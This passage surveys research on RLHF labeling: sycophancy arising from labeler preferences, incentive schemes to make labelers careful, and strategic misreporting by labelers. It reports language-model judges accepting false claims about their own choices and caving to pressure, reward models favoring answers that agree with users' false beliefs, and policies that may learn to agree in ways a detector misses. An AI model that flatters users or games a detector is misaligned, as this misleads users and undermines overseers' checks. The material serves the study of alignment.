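Using language models instead of people as judges introduces other weaknesses. Wu calmly told fifteen models that they had chosen the response they had in fact rejected. Nine models accepted this false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4% and 33% of the time. Some models became much easier to mislead when their first answers contained no reasoning. DeepSeek-R1, for example, went from accepting the claim 1.5% of the time to 52%. When Wu correctly stated a model's choice but urged it to reconsider,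 the median model changed its choice 91% of the time.

### When labelers like agreement

Sycophancy is the tendency of an AI system to endorse what a user believes even when the belief is false. Shapira and colleagues trace it to comparisons between responses that agree with a user's false belief and responses that correct it. For a given prompt, they define the labelers' bias as

$$B = \mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{P(\text{agreeing} \succ \text{correcting})}{P(\text{correcting} \succ \text{agreeing})}\right],$$

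where the average covers pairs of agreeing and correcting responses from the reference model. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, $B$ equals the average reward of agreeing responses minus that of correcting ones. Under sufficiently light training, agreement spreads when $B$ is positive and declines when it is negative. If Bradley-Terry fits badly, $B$ and the gap in fitted rewards can have opposite signs.

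$B$ can be positive even when labelers don't lean to one side of a debate, because they may favor whichever response supports the person asking. The bias can therefore appear on prompts from both sides.

$B$ can be negative even when agreeing responses usually win. Suppose every correction has a reward of 0. Four in five agreeing responses are tactful and have a reward of 1, while the fifth endorses something plainly dangerous and has a reward of −5. Agreeing responses then win

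$$0.8\,\sigma(1) + 0.2\,\sigma(-5) \approx 59\%$$

of comparisons, but their average reward is $0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times (-5) = -0.2$. The rare, decisive defeats outweigh the many narrow wins. A developer who checked only how often agreement wins would predict the wrong direction of change under light training.

The average is just as misleading under stronger training. In this example, agreement declines only if $\tau$ is above about 13. At $\tau = 0.5$, training nearly eliminates the dangerous responses but makes the tactful ones more common. If half of the reference model's responses agree with the user, about 86% of the trained policy's responses do. The change in agreement again depends on the average of $e^{r/\tau}$, which gives most weight to the highest-scoring responses.

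To find out how often reward models favor agreement, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added a user's wrong belief, or had the user challenge a correct answer. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses, which publicly available reward models scored. The agreeing responses scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of prompts. Choosing the highest-scoring of several responses from another model made sycophancy more common on those prompts and rarer on the rest. The researchers used different instructions for the two kinds of response, so the scores may partly reflect a difference in style.

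In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o sycophantic. Shapira and colleagues cite reports in which OpenAI attributed a regression in behavior to giving too much weight to short-term preference signals in training. That explanation is consistent with the mechanism Shapira and colleagues describe, but it doesn't establish whether agreement scored higher on average or only among the highest-scoring responses.

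Sycophancy may also depend on who supplies the labels. Users who rate replies to their own prompts may believe the misconception in the prompt and so prefer replies that agree with it. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that training on such ratings produces more sycophancy than training on labels from independent people, but they did not test this.

Their proposed repair subtracts a penalty from the reward of every response that endorses a false belief. In the notation of the earlier formula for spreading traits, the penalty for a prompt is

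$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\ \tau \log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}.$$

This penalty stops training from increasing agreement while keeping the policy as close as possible to the one ordinary RLHF would produce. In the example, $\lambda$ is about 0.89, and the share of agreeing responses stays at 50%. The penalty doesn't make the policy less sycophantic than the reference model. It also requires a reliable way to detect agreement with a false belief, and a policy trained against an imperfect detector may learn to agree in ways the detector misses. Shapira and colleagues did not test the penalty in training, but they cite earlier work in which a similar one reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling.

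### Training labelers to fit the model

Most of these repairs change the learner to suit the labelers, but developers can also try to change the labelers. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell et al., 2025) pursues this idea. According to Wu, it shows that simple changes to a task's wording or display shift what labelers prefer.

Such influence could remove real errors. A labeler who sees the error messages, or is instructed to check each factual claim, can make a better judgment without any change in values. In Xing's terms, the intervention raises $\beta$. In other cases it changes the default $\eta$ or gives people a new criterion. The labels then fit the preference model better whether or not the labelers care about what the model measures, so we cannot conclude from a better fit that the intervention worked as intended.

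Choice blindness research gives this worry some support. Wu cites experiments in which people who were given a face they had not chosen favored it in later choices. In other experiments Wu cites, researchers secretly reversed people's answers to a political survey, which shifted how those people intended to vote. Unlike open training, these manipulations deceived people, but they show that the way researchers elicit a preference can change it.

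How much this matters depends on which of Coyne's roles the labeler has. In the extension role, such training is part of the job. But if the labels are meant to be evidence of the public's values, the training can replace the public's view with the designers'.

Developers can test for some of this. Ghafouri and colleagues list signs of a genuine preference: it stays stable over time and across equivalent wordings, fits the person's related attitudes, and predicts what they choose. A developer could apply these tests to trained labelers some weeks later, without the instructions on the screen. Consistent answers alone would not show that labelers understood the criterion, because someone who has learned to read "helpful" as "detailed" will consistently rate detail instead of helpfulness. Developers can detect that kind of error by interviewing labelers about how they understood the criterion,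 or by comparing groups that may read it differently.

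## Paying labelers to answer carefully

Clearer instructions don't help if a labeler never reads the answers. Cox's September 2026 report for 404 Media on contractors who lost their jobs for using AI quotes a person who has worked on models for various AI companies and who either chooses outputs at random or deliberately picks the worst one. They doubted that this made much difference among hundreds of other raters, but felt they were "getting paid to make AI worse", according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*.

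One of the contractors Cox interviewed said people use AI for the work "all the time". Other contractors review the work and look for repeated words, too many em dashes and suspiciously fast answers. An internal guide bans AI-detection software as unreliable. It also bars reviewers from revealing why they suspect someone, because doing so would make AI use easier to hide. Mercor, a company that hires some of the contractors, told Cox that it removes anyone it confirms has used AI.

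The evidence is thin, consisting of internal documents and interviews with four anonymous people, and it includes no estimate of how many labels are affected. Dismissals are a poor measure of how many labelers used AI, because they miss everyone who hid it and may include people whom reviewers wrongly suspected. The person who admitted picking the worst outputs may not have worked on OpenAI's models.

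A deliberately reversed label does twice as much damage as a random one. Suppose honest labelers prefer A to B 73% of the time. If a tenth of labels are coin flips, A's share falls to 70.7%. If a tenth are reversed, it falls to 68.4%. Discouraging labelers who reverse answers to influence the trained model requires different remedies from discouraging those who only want to save effort.

### Effort as a hidden choice

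Economists describe this situation with a principal-agent model. A company (the principal) offers a contract, and a labeler (the agent) then decides how much effort to make. Effort is costly to the labeler, and the company can't observe it. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, assume that a labeler judges each pair carefully with probability $\eta$ and otherwise flips a coin. If $p$ is the probability that a careful labeler chooses A, then

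$$P(\text{A chosen}) = \eta\,p + \frac{1-\eta}{2}.$$

Carelessness pulls every probability towards 50% and shrinks large reward gaps most. If $\eta$ is 0.8, no answer can win more than 90% of comparisons. The fitted reward model then estimates a true gap of 1 as 0.78 and a true gap of 4 as 2.05, so it understates the first by about a fifth and the second by about half.

Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, also consider a version in which low effort multiplies every reward gap by the same number $\theta$, between 0 and 1. A developer could undo that distortion by lowering $\tau$, the strength of the penalty for drifting from the reference model, in the same proportion. Adjusting $\tau$ cannot undo the distortion from coin flips, because they change the gaps' relative sizes.

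### How many labels a company must check

The usual way to monitor labelers is to have an expert judge some of the same pairs. If the expert chooses A with probability $p_e$, the labeler and the expert agree with probability

$$\frac{1+c\,\eta}{2}, \qquad c = 4\big(p-\tfrac12\big)\big(p_e-\tfrac12\big).$$

When the two answers in a pair are close in quality, $c$ is near zero and agreement with the expert is almost no evidence of effort. Suppose a company wants to distinguish a labeler who reads every pair from one who reads 80% of them, with at most a 5% chance of error either way. On pairs where a careful labeler and the expert each choose the better answer 73% of the time, the two labelers agree with the expert 60.6% and 58.5% of the time, and the company must check about 5,800 labels. If a careful labeler and the expert each choose the better answer 99% of the time, the agreement rates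 are 98% and 88%, and about 65 labels are enough.

*How Humans Help LLMs* calculates the best that any test could do, even one that knew the true preference probabilities. On three of the four datasets, a reliable verdict needed 100 to 500 labels per person. If a labeler produces 1,000 labels a week, weekly checks would take so much expert time that the company could have the experts do the labeling instead. The fourth dataset, Skywork, needed far fewer labels because most of its pairs have a clear winner.

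As an alternative, Liu and colleagues propose showing labelers some pairs twice. A labeler gives the same answer both times with probability $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\eta(1-\delta)$, where $\eta$ is the share of pairs they read and $\delta$ measures how often a careful labeler is inconsistent. If $\delta$ is 0.1, a labeler who reads every pair agrees with themselves 95% of the time, and one who reads 80% of the pairs agrees 86% of the time. About 110 repeated pairs can distinguish the two labelers.

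Checking whether labelers make the same choice twice doesn't penalize unusual tastes. It works better than an expert's check if careful people disagree with each other more than with themselves. That may not hold when the two answers being compared are close, since Ghafouri and colleagues found many inconsistent ratings even among people who passed attention checks. A labeler can also be consistent without reading, by always choosing the longer answer or by using the same chatbot both times.

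### Golden questions and bonuses

A golden question is a task with a known answer, mixed in with the others to check a labeler's care. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* estimates effort from the answers $d_1,\dots,d_n$ to $n$ such questions by maximum likelihood:

$$\hat\theta = \arg\max_{\theta} \sum_{i=1}^n \log p(d_i;\theta).$$

In the coin-flip model, if every careful person gets the golden questions right, a labeler's estimated effort is twice their share of correct answers on those questions, minus 1. A labeler with 90 correct answers out of 100 has an estimated effort of 0.8. The contract pays a base wage $W_0$ and adds a bonus $W_b$ if the estimate passes a test, such as exceeding a threshold.

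Liu and colleagues prove that some contract of this form makes a labeler choose exactly the effort the company would want if it could see and pay for effort directly. But the labeler dislikes uncertain pay, so the company has to compensate them for the risk of losing the bonus by bad luck. The resulting loss shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n\log n}$.

That is much slower than in ordinary statistical testing, where the chance of error falls exponentially with $n$. The difference arises because labelers adjust their effort to the test. Suppose the bonus requires 85 correct answers out of 100. A labeler who reads 90% of the questions will almost certainly pass, but reading only 80% still gives a 96% chance, so they may decide that the extra 10% isn't worth the effort. If the company adds more questions and keeps the threshold at 85%, passing becomes easier to predict, and labelers can safely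 let their accuracy fall closer to the threshold.

Paying in proportion to the measured quality works better in theory. *How Humans Help LLMs* proves that the loss then shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of golden questions, and that no contract can make it shrink faster. Quadrupling the number of golden questions cuts the loss by a factor of about 2.3 under the bonus and 4 under proportional pay. These results hold for large $n$, so they don't show which contract is cheaper with 30 questions.

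Golden questions should have clear answers and look like ordinary tasks. Liu and colleagues select them with a reward model, choosing the pairs whose predicted preference is furthest from 50%. On most of the six human-labeled datasets they tested, the reward model matched the human choice on more than 90% of the tenth of pairs it was most certain about. The researchers suggest that experts filter the selection and that companies use between a few tens and a hundred questions, since labelers can learn to recognize a small set.

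They then tested the questions on 90 people recruited through Prolific, a website for paid studies. Some of the checks were golden questions, and others were explicit instructions such as "Please select the first option". People who answered all their golden questions correctly were more accurate on the remaining tasks than people who missed at least one. The difference in accuracy was smaller between people who followed all the explicit instructions and people who missed at least one.

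This shows that golden questions are better at identifying careful labelers, not that they make people more careful. Someone who skims may also get the obvious pairs right and guess on the hard ones, where careful judgment is most valuable.

### When an AI draft is nearly always right

Many labeling platforms show labelers an AI system's suggested answer and ask them to correct it. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) shows that paying these labelers for correct answers becomes extremely expensive as the AI system improves.

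Suppose the draft is wrong 1% of the time, and checking an item costs the labeler $1 in effort but catches every error. If the company pays a bonus $R$ for each correct answer, a labeler who submits the draft unread earns the bonus 99% of the time. Checking raises the expected bonus by only $0.01R$, so it is worthwhile only if $R$ is at least $100. Almost every answer is correct, so the company pays about $100 per item to get a check that costs $1. If the error rate falls to 0.1%, the bonus must be at least $1,000.

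Checking only some answers doesn't lower the average cost of bonuses. If the company verifies one item in ten, the bonus on each verified item must be ten times as large to give labelers the same incentive.

Yin and colleagues prove two general versions of this result. Let $p$ now be the AI system's error rate. If pay is a linear function of which answers are correct and labelers don't mind risk, the average payment needed to maintain any fixed level of effort is at least $C/p$, where $C$ depends on that level. For any other rule that pays more when more answers are correct, the average payment must be at least

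$$\mu^{-1}\!\Big(C\log\frac1p\Big),$$

where $\mu$ is the labeler's utility from money. This covers bonuses for overall accuracy, ordinary golden questions and checks against other labelers. The second limit rises much more slowly. If labelers don't mind risk, lowering the error rate from 1% to 0.01% multiplies the first limit by 100 but only doubles the second. However, the second limit is only a minimum, and the theorem doesn't provide a contract that achieves it.

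Both results assume that payments can't be negative. If fines were allowed, a company in the example could make checking worthwhile by paying labelers only $2 per item and fining them slightly more than $100 for each error. But few people would accept a job in which one missed error costs as much as they earn from 50 items.

The proposed solution is to plant errors. The company makes a random share $\rho$ of the drafts wrong on purpose and pays a bonus $b$ when the labeler corrects one. Yin and colleagues call these sentinel tasks. A labeler who wants the bonus has to check every item, because they can't tell in advance which ones are sentinels. If $q(e)$ is the chance that effort $e$ catches an error, and $c(e)$ is now the cost of that effort, the labeler's best choice satisfies

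$$\rho\,\mu(b)\,q'(e) = c'(e).$$

The AI system's natural error rate doesn't appear in this formula. If a tenth of the items have planted errors and checking an item costs $1, a bonus of $10 is enough, and the company pays an average of $1 per item however accurate the AI system is.

In simulations that combined sentinels with a method for choosing which items to label, Yin and colleagues needed about 80% less money than competing methods to estimate public approval from survey data with the same precision. For an estimate from protein data, the saving was about 70%. The simulated labelers had an assumed effort cost and knew the rules, including the share of planted errors. The simulations therefore didn't test whether real people would notice the errors or recognize them as planted. To make planted errors harder to recognize, the researchers suggest reusing real mistakes that people corrected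 in the past.

Sentinels also reveal a weakness in using a reward model to choose golden questions. That method selects pairs on which an AI system is confident and usually right, so a labeler who secretly uses a chatbot will probably pass. To catch such a labeler, the company needs pairs that people find clear but common chatbots get wrong. Yin and colleagues accept this approach when a company doesn't control the AI tool, but warn that it may make the tasks less representative.

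### Paying for agreement without an answer key

Golden questions and sentinels both require a known answer. For a matter of taste, such as which of two jokes is funnier, a company can only compare labelers with one another.

Suppose two labelers each earn $1 if they choose the same joke from a pair. If both answer honestly and each prefers the first joke 73% of the time, they agree 61% of the time. If both always choose the joke on the left without reading either, they agree every time. Paying for agreement therefore rewards labelers more for ignoring the jokes than for answering honestly.

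Peer prediction is a family of payment rules that try to remove this gain by comparing people's answers more selectively. Chen, Feng and Yu (2024), in *Carrot and Stick*, design one for comparisons. Suppose Ann compares A with B, Ben compares C with B, and Cal compares C with A. Record each answer as $+1$ if the person prefers the first option named and $-1$ if they prefer the second. Ann's payment is

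$$s_{\text{Ann}}\,s_{\text{Ben}} - s_{\text{Ann}}\,s_{\text{Cal}}.$$

Ann earns a bonus if her answer matches Ben's and pays a penalty if it matches Cal's. If Ann prefers A, her judgment is evidence that A is good and B is poor, so she should expect Ben to be more likely to choose C over B than Cal is to choose C over A. Her honest answer, $+1$, is therefore more likely to match Ben's than Cal's. If everyone always answers $+1$ without reading, the bonus and the penalty cancel and Ann gets nothing.

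The table applies the rule to three answers with rewards of 2, 1 and 0, where everyone follows the Bradley-Terry model.

| Ann's pair | Third answer | Average payment if Ann is honest | If Ann flips a coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | C | 0.14 | 0 |
| A and C | B | 0.70 | 0 |
| B and C | A | 0.14 | 0 |

If Ann is equally likely to get each pair, she earns 0.33 units on average by answering honestly. A single payment can be as low as −2, so a company would probably add a fixed amount to every payment.

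### Why the rule needs transitive preferences

The rule assumes strong stochastic transitivity. If more than half of labelers prefer A to B and more than half prefer B to C, then

$$P(A \succ C) > \max\{P(A \succ B),\ P(B \succ C)\}.$$

The Bradley-Terry model satisfies this condition whenever the three rewards differ. The condition fails in the earlier example, where A beats B and B beats C 73% of the time, but A beats C only 60% of the time. If Ann answers honestly there, she earns an average of −0.12 on A and B, −0.12 on B and C, and 0.18 on A and C. Her overall average is −0.02, so she would do slightly better by flipping a coin.

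Labelers must also expect others to judge much as they do, and must have no reason to favor an answer before reading. Under these assumptions, Chen and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody can gain by changing their own strategy while the others remain honest. Honesty also pays more than any other equilibrium in which everyone uses the same strategy, except the one in which everyone reverses their answers, which pays the same. No other payment based on these three answers makes honesty Ann's best choice whenever her answer is more likely to match Ben's than Cal's, except versions of this rule that change the scale or add amounts she can't influence.

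Chen and colleagues tried the rule on data from 249 people who had ranked ten kinds of sushi. More than 75% would have received a positive payment for their real preferences, compared with about half if everyone had answered at random. To limit disagreement, the researchers chose women aged 30 to 49 who had all taken more than five minutes over their rankings and had mostly grown up in the same parts of Japan. Nobody received these payments, so the data can't show whether the rule changes behavior.

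For language models, the payment rule needs at least three answers to each prompt, but many datasets have only two. Adding the required comparisons can make the dataset up to six times as large, although the extra labels also help connect the answers.

### Rewarding agreement between rankings

Labelers who see several answers can rank them instead. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement*, compare each labeler's ranking with everyone else's. For each of the other people, the labeler gains one unit for every pair of answers that both rank in the same order and loses one for every pair they rank differently. With $M$ answers, the total is

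$$\sum_{\text{other labelers}} \left[\binom{M}{2} - 2d\right],$$

where $d$, called the Kendall tau distance, is the number of pairs ranked differently. With four replies, two labelers who disagree about one of the six pairs earn $5 - 1 = 4$ each from the comparison.

The researchers assume that nobody has a reason to favor one answer before reading them, and that each labeler is more likely to perceive the true order of two answers than the reverse. Some labelers may be more accurate than others. After judging the answers, each labeler should therefore expect any other labeler to be more likely to agree than disagree with them about every pair.

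If the other labelers are honest, an honest ranking earns the highest average payment and gives at least as good a chance of reaching any given amount as a dishonest one. This is useful if labelers are risk-averse or need a minimum score to be hired again. To prove the result about chances, the researchers turn a dishonest ranking into the honest one by repeatedly swapping neighboring answers that are in the wrong order, which never lowers the chance of reaching any given amount.

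This guarantee covers the case where one labeler deviates while everyone else is honest. If all labelers submit the same fixed ranking, they agree perfectly and earn the maximum without reading anything. The proposed fix is to shuffle and rephrase the answers for each person. Labelers who all rank the answers in the order shown then submit different rankings and earn nothing on average. If labelers can't coordinate on an answer's position or label, honest ranking pays the most, tied only with everyone reversing their honest rankings.

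In simulations with 25 labelers, payments under this rule tracked the quality of a labeler's ranking more closely than under six alternatives, including the one in *Carrot and Stick*. On the sushi data, average pay fell as the researchers scrambled a person's real ranking more, but at some payment levels the real ranking was no more likely than a scrambled one to earn at least that much. These tests had no paid participants either.

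### Making effort worthwhile

In both peer prediction models, labelers learn their preferences without effort, but in practice they have to read each pair. In the example with rewards of 2, 1 and 0, a labeler who reads earns 0.33 units more than one who answers blindly, if the others are honest. The unit must therefore be worth more than three times the effort of reading a pair. If everyone else answers blindly, reading earns nothing extra, however large the unit is. *Carrot and Stick* makes blind answers unprofitable, but everyone answering blindly is still an equilibrium.

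Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan, in *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, include effort and honesty in the same principal-agent model. In this 2025 work, they define three properties that a payment rule should have:

- Uninformed Equilibrium Incompatibility, which concerns equilibria in which people answer without information.
- ω-Bayes-Nash Incentive Compatibility, a version of the usual requirement that honesty be a labeler's best response to honest colleagues.
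- Effort Competitiveness, which concerns the incentive to make an effort.

The researchers propose a rule called Acyclic Peer Agreement and say that they hope to prove it can satisfy all three.

### Shared shortcuts and shared AI tools

Shuffling the answers stops labelers from coordinating on position, but they can still coordinate on something visible in the text, such as by all ranking the longest answer first. In *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement*, Chen and colleagues illustrate this problem with people who rank peer reviews by the authors' institutions instead of by quality. The paper's guarantee assumes that labelers have no such signals.

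An AI tool can have the same effect without labelers coordinating. If many of them use the same chatbot, they will make the same mistakes, and a rule based on agreement will count those mistakes as evidence of care. The table gives the average payments under the *Carrot and Stick* rule for the answers with rewards of 2, 1 and 0.

| What labelers do | Average payment |
|---|---|
| Everyone answers blindly | 0 |
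| Everyone judges honestly | 0.33 |
| One person uses an AI tool that always picks the more popular answer, while the others are honest | 0.51 |
| Everyone uses the same AI tool, or ranks by length | 0.67 |

A labeler earns more by using the tool even if no one else uses it, because it predicts other people's preferences more reliably than the labeler's own judgment. The last row would be the same even if neither the tool nor the length of an answer had anything to do with quality, as long as everyone gets the same ranking. These results are consistent with the theorem, which assumes labelers have only their own judgments to go on.

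Groups can also assign different strategies to different members. Chen and colleagues acknowledge in *Carrot and Stick* that such arrangements might pay more than honesty, but consider them unlikely because they require complex coordination. Pairing labelers at random makes coordination harder, since they don't know whose answers will determine their pay. But the contractors in Cox's report already ask one another for advice in Slack channels, so a simple shared rule could spread easily.

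### When an unusual taste looks like carelessness

A labeler may also disagree with colleagues because their tastes differ. *Carrot and Stick* gives the example of ranking phone features. Early adopters want the newest technology, while late adopters want stability and a low price. An early adopter whose pay depends on the answers of two late adopters may earn more by misreporting.

Suppose 80% of labelers give A, B and C rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and the other 20% give them 0, 1 and 2. Under the *Carrot and Stick* rule, an honest member of the majority earns 0.20 on average, and an honest member of the minority loses 0.20. A labeler who answers without reading earns zero. Labelers who know they are in the minority can earn the most by reporting the majority's preferences, and the company would then see a consensus that doesn't exist.

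That may be acceptable in Coyne's extension role if the majority shares the designers' taste, but not if the labels are supposed to represent the public. Estimating labelers' reliability without tying their pay to it would remove the incentive to imitate the majority, but could still misclassify labelers in the minority as careless.

Golden questions are less likely to penalize labelers with unusual tastes if almost everyone agrees on the answers. Repeated pairs are safer still, because they compare a labeler only with themselves. A company could use golden questions to check that labelers are reading, and repeated pairs to check that their judgments of taste are consistent. A labeler who uses one chatbot throughout could still pass both checks, and the company can't plant a known error in questions of taste to catch them, because those questions have no known wrong answer.

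## Labelers who misreport to steer the model

Bonuses for careful work appeal to labelers who care about their pay and effort. Some labelers also care what the trained model will do. Someone who wants a chatbot to favor one political side, or to write shorter answers, may read every pair carefully and still report false preferences, because false reports move the model further in the direction they want than honest ones would.

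### What it means for honesty to pay

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) formalizes this problem with $k$ labelers. Labeler $i$'s reward for an output is a weighted sum of known features, $r_i(x,y)=\theta_i^\top\phi(x,y)$, and the weights $\theta_i$ differ from person to person. Each labeler receives a fixed set of $n$ pairs. An honest labeler labels them according to the Bradley-Terry model with their true weights. A strategic labeler picks false weights $\tilde\theta_i$ and labels the pairs as if those were their true weights. The developer sees only the labels and wants the policy with the highest social welfare.

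A training method is strategyproof if no labeler can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. Write $J_i(\pi)$ for labeler $i$'s average true reward from policy $\pi$. Let $D_i^*$ be the labeler's honest labels, $\tilde D_i$ the labels from false weights, and $D_{-i}$ everyone else's labels. The method is strategyproof if

$$\mathbb{E}\big[J_i(\hat\pi(D_i^*, D_{-i}))\big] \ \ge\ \mathbb{E}\big[J_i(\hat\pi(\tilde D_i, D_{-i}))\big]$$

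for every labeler, every choice of false weights and every set of labels from the others. If misreporting can gain a labeler at most $\varepsilon$, the method is $\varepsilon$-strategyproof.

### When exaggeration pays

Suppose labelers disagree about only one feature, such as how formal the answers are, and the developer can set it anywhere from −1 to 1. Three labelers value the feature at +1, −0.4 and −0.4, so a setting of $z$ is worth $z$ to the first and $-0.4z$ to each of the others. The developer estimates these three values and chooses the setting with the highest average utility, which is +1 if the average of the estimates is positive and −1 if it is negative.

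| Reports | Average report | Setting | True utilities | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1, −0.4, −0.4 (honest) | +0.07 | +1 | +1, −0.4, −0.4 | +0.07 |
| +1, −1, −0.4 (the second labeler exaggerates) | −0.13 | −1 | −1, +0.4, +0.4 | −0.07 |

By reporting −1, the second labeler raises their own utility from −0.4 to +0.4 but makes the group worse off on average. Exaggerating in the direction they really favor can only push the setting their way, so the lie carries no risk and they don't need to know what anyone else reports. If all three exaggerate as far as they can, averaging turns into a majority vote and the setting is again −1.

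The developer sees only comparisons, and in those, lying can make a labeler look more careful. When the second labeler compares an answer at +1 with one at −1, the gap in their true reward is 0.8, so if honest they choose the less formal answer 69% of the time. To pass for someone who values the feature at −1, they choose it 88% of the time. If the developer shows them the same pair twice, they make the same choice both times 57% of the time when honest and 79% when lying. A check that rewards consistency would therefore favor misreporting.

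A labeler who has only mild preferences but judges with unusual care would also produce those labels. For a related reason, Kleine Buening and colleagues define misreporting as choosing false weights. They argue that if labelers could also flip individual labels after making an honest choice, it would be hard to tell manipulation from the correction of random mistakes.

### How much damage one labeler can do

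Several training methods try to serve labelers with different preferences by estimating a separate reward function for each. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that labelers can manipulate two of these methods. Pessimistic Social Welfare maximizes a cautious estimate of average utility, so exaggeration works much as it does in the example. MaxMin-RLHF maximizes the utility of the worst-off labeler, so labelers have a reason to appear worse off than they are.

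Suppose output A scores 0.5 on each of two features, while B scores 0.75 on the first and 0 on the second. Labeler 1 cares only about the first feature, with a weight of 1, and labeler 2 gives each feature a weight of 0.5. A is worth 0.5 to both labelers. B is worth 0.75 to labeler 1 but only 0.375 to labeler 2, so MaxMin-RLHF chooses A. If labeler 1 claims to dislike the second feature as much as they like the first, A appears to be worth 0 to them. The method then chooses B, and labeler 1 gets 0.75 instead of 0.5.

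One strategic labeler can also destroy nearly all the welfare that the others would have had. The proof uses a feature that nobody cares about. For example, suppose ten labelers care only about accuracy and an eleventh cares only about puns, each with a weight of 1. Output A scores 0.990 on accuracy and 0 on puns. Output B scores 0 on accuracy, 0.1 on puns and 0.995 on the number of semicolons, the feature nobody cares about. With honest reports, A's total is 9.9 and B's is 0.1. But if the eleventh labeler instead reports a weight of 10 on semicolons, B's apparent total is 9.95 and the method chooses B. The eleventh labeler gains 0.1, while total welfare falls from 9.9 to 0.1.

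This labeler had to claim a preference ten times as strong as anyone else's. With 1,000 labelers, the same construction needs a claim 999 times as strong. Comparisons can hardly convey such a claim, because very large gaps in reward all produce nearly the same labels. If a labeler always chooses the same option, the gap that the method infers depends on the developer's limit on the size of the rewards. With no limit, maximum likelihood returns an infinite gap.

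A standard fit to everyone's pooled comparisons is less vulnerable to misreporting because each label counts as one vote, but it largely ignores how much people care. A method that responds to strength of preference can serve a minority with a lot at stake, but people can then gain by pretending to belong to that minority.

### What strategyproofness costs

To deter exaggeration, a developer could look for a strategyproof method, under which labelers never gain by misreporting. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that any such method does badly for some populations. In the worst case, its average welfare is at most $1/k$ of the best attainable, where $k$ is the number of labelers, even with unlimited labels. The abstract of their NeurIPS 2025 paper includes the words "in the worst case", but the preprint's abstract left them out and so seemed to claim that every strategyproof method always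 performs $k$ times worse than the best attainable.

The proof turns an election into an RLHF problem. Each candidate becomes an output, and each voter becomes a labeler who values their favorite output at 1, their second choice at just under 1, and every other output at almost 0. A strategyproof training method applied to these labelers is therefore a strategyproof voting rule. By the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, a voting rule that involves no chance and can elect at least three different candidates is strategyproof only if it is a dictatorship, meaning that it always elects one particular voter's favorite.

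So the method must either always choose one labeler's favorite output or choose from only two outputs. Suppose there are ten labelers and it always chooses the favorite of one. That output may be worth 1 to that labeler and almost nothing to the other nine, while the labeler's second choice is everyone else's favorite. Average utility is then about 0.1, when nearly 1 was available. If the method can choose from only two outputs, everyone may prefer a third and value those two at almost nothing.

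The preprint's extension of this proof to methods that use chance has a gap. It relies on the false claim that every strategyproof rule of this kind is a random mixture of dictatorships and of rules restricted to two fixed outputs. One counterexample is to pick a labeler at random and flip a coin between that person's two favorite outputs. This rule is strategyproof because naming any other output can only hurt the labeler. In the population that the proof uses, all labelers have different favorites but share a second choice, so the rule achieves at least half of the best attainable welfare, not $1/k$. Its share does fall to about $1/k$ if the shared choice comes third and everyone values their top three almost equally. The bound may therefore still hold for methods that use chance, but proving it would require a different argument.

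The theorem does not show how often such populations occur. It also relies on the assumption that labelers can have any preferences over at least three outputs. In the example with one feature, only −1 and +1 can be best, so a simple majority vote is strategyproof without being a dictatorship. Majority voting still lowers welfare there, because the majority chooses −1, which gives an average utility of −0.07.

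### RLHF as a vote on one issue at a time

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) reaches a seemingly opposite conclusion. It proves that ordinary RLHF, which pools all the labels, approaches a strategyproof vote as the labels become noiseless (a labeler whose labels are noiseless always chooses the answer they prefer).

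In their model, the trained system answers questions by choosing between two answers, with the probabilities that the fitted rewards imply. Let $\mu_z$ be the share of labels on question $z$ that favor the first answer, and let $\Delta_n(z)$ be person $n$'s utility from the first answer minus their utility from the second. If the system faces the same mix of questions as the labelers did, person $n$'s average utility, relative to a system that chooses at random, is

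$$U_n = \mathbb{E}_z\big[(\mu_z - \tfrac12)\,\Delta_n(z)\big].$$

Everyone would get the same average utility from a system that answered each question by copying one of its labels at random.

Each question contributes a separate term, and a labeler can change $\mu_z$ only through their own labels on that question. Choosing the answer they like less would lower their utility on that question without raising it on any other. A labeler whose honest choices are noiseless therefore cannot gain by misreporting them. Social choice theorists call this kind of rule voting by issues. If each labeler supplies the same share of the labels on every question, the rule is equivalent to a random dictatorship, which picks a labeler at random and follows that person's preferences.

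When labels are noisy, labelers again have an incentive to exaggerate. The table uses the same three labelers who disagree about formality, but the system now chooses between an answer at +1 and one at −1. Each labeler supplies a third of the labels, and the reliability $\beta$ multiplies every labeler's reward gaps.

| $\beta$ | How often the second labeler honestly chooses −1 | Their utility if honest | Their utility if they always choose −1 |
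|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 0.00 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 92% | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 99.97% | 0.13 | 0.13 |

As the share of honest choices favoring one option approaches 100%, the labeler has less and less room to exaggerate. They could still misreport which option they prefer, but that would work against their own interests.

Another result in the same paper explains why averaging fails. A rule is strategyproof exactly when each labeler's menu of possible outcomes depends only on the other labelers' reports and the rule always gives the labeler their favorite outcome from that menu. In the averaging example, the other two reports add up to +0.6, so the second labeler can get a setting of −1 by reporting anything below −0.6. Their honest report of −0.4 gets them +1, which is not their favorite.

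### What separates the two results

One difference is the noise in the labels. Kleine Buening and colleagues let labelers misstate how strong their preferences are, and the methods they criticize respond to that strength. Noiseless labels show only which option the labeler chose.

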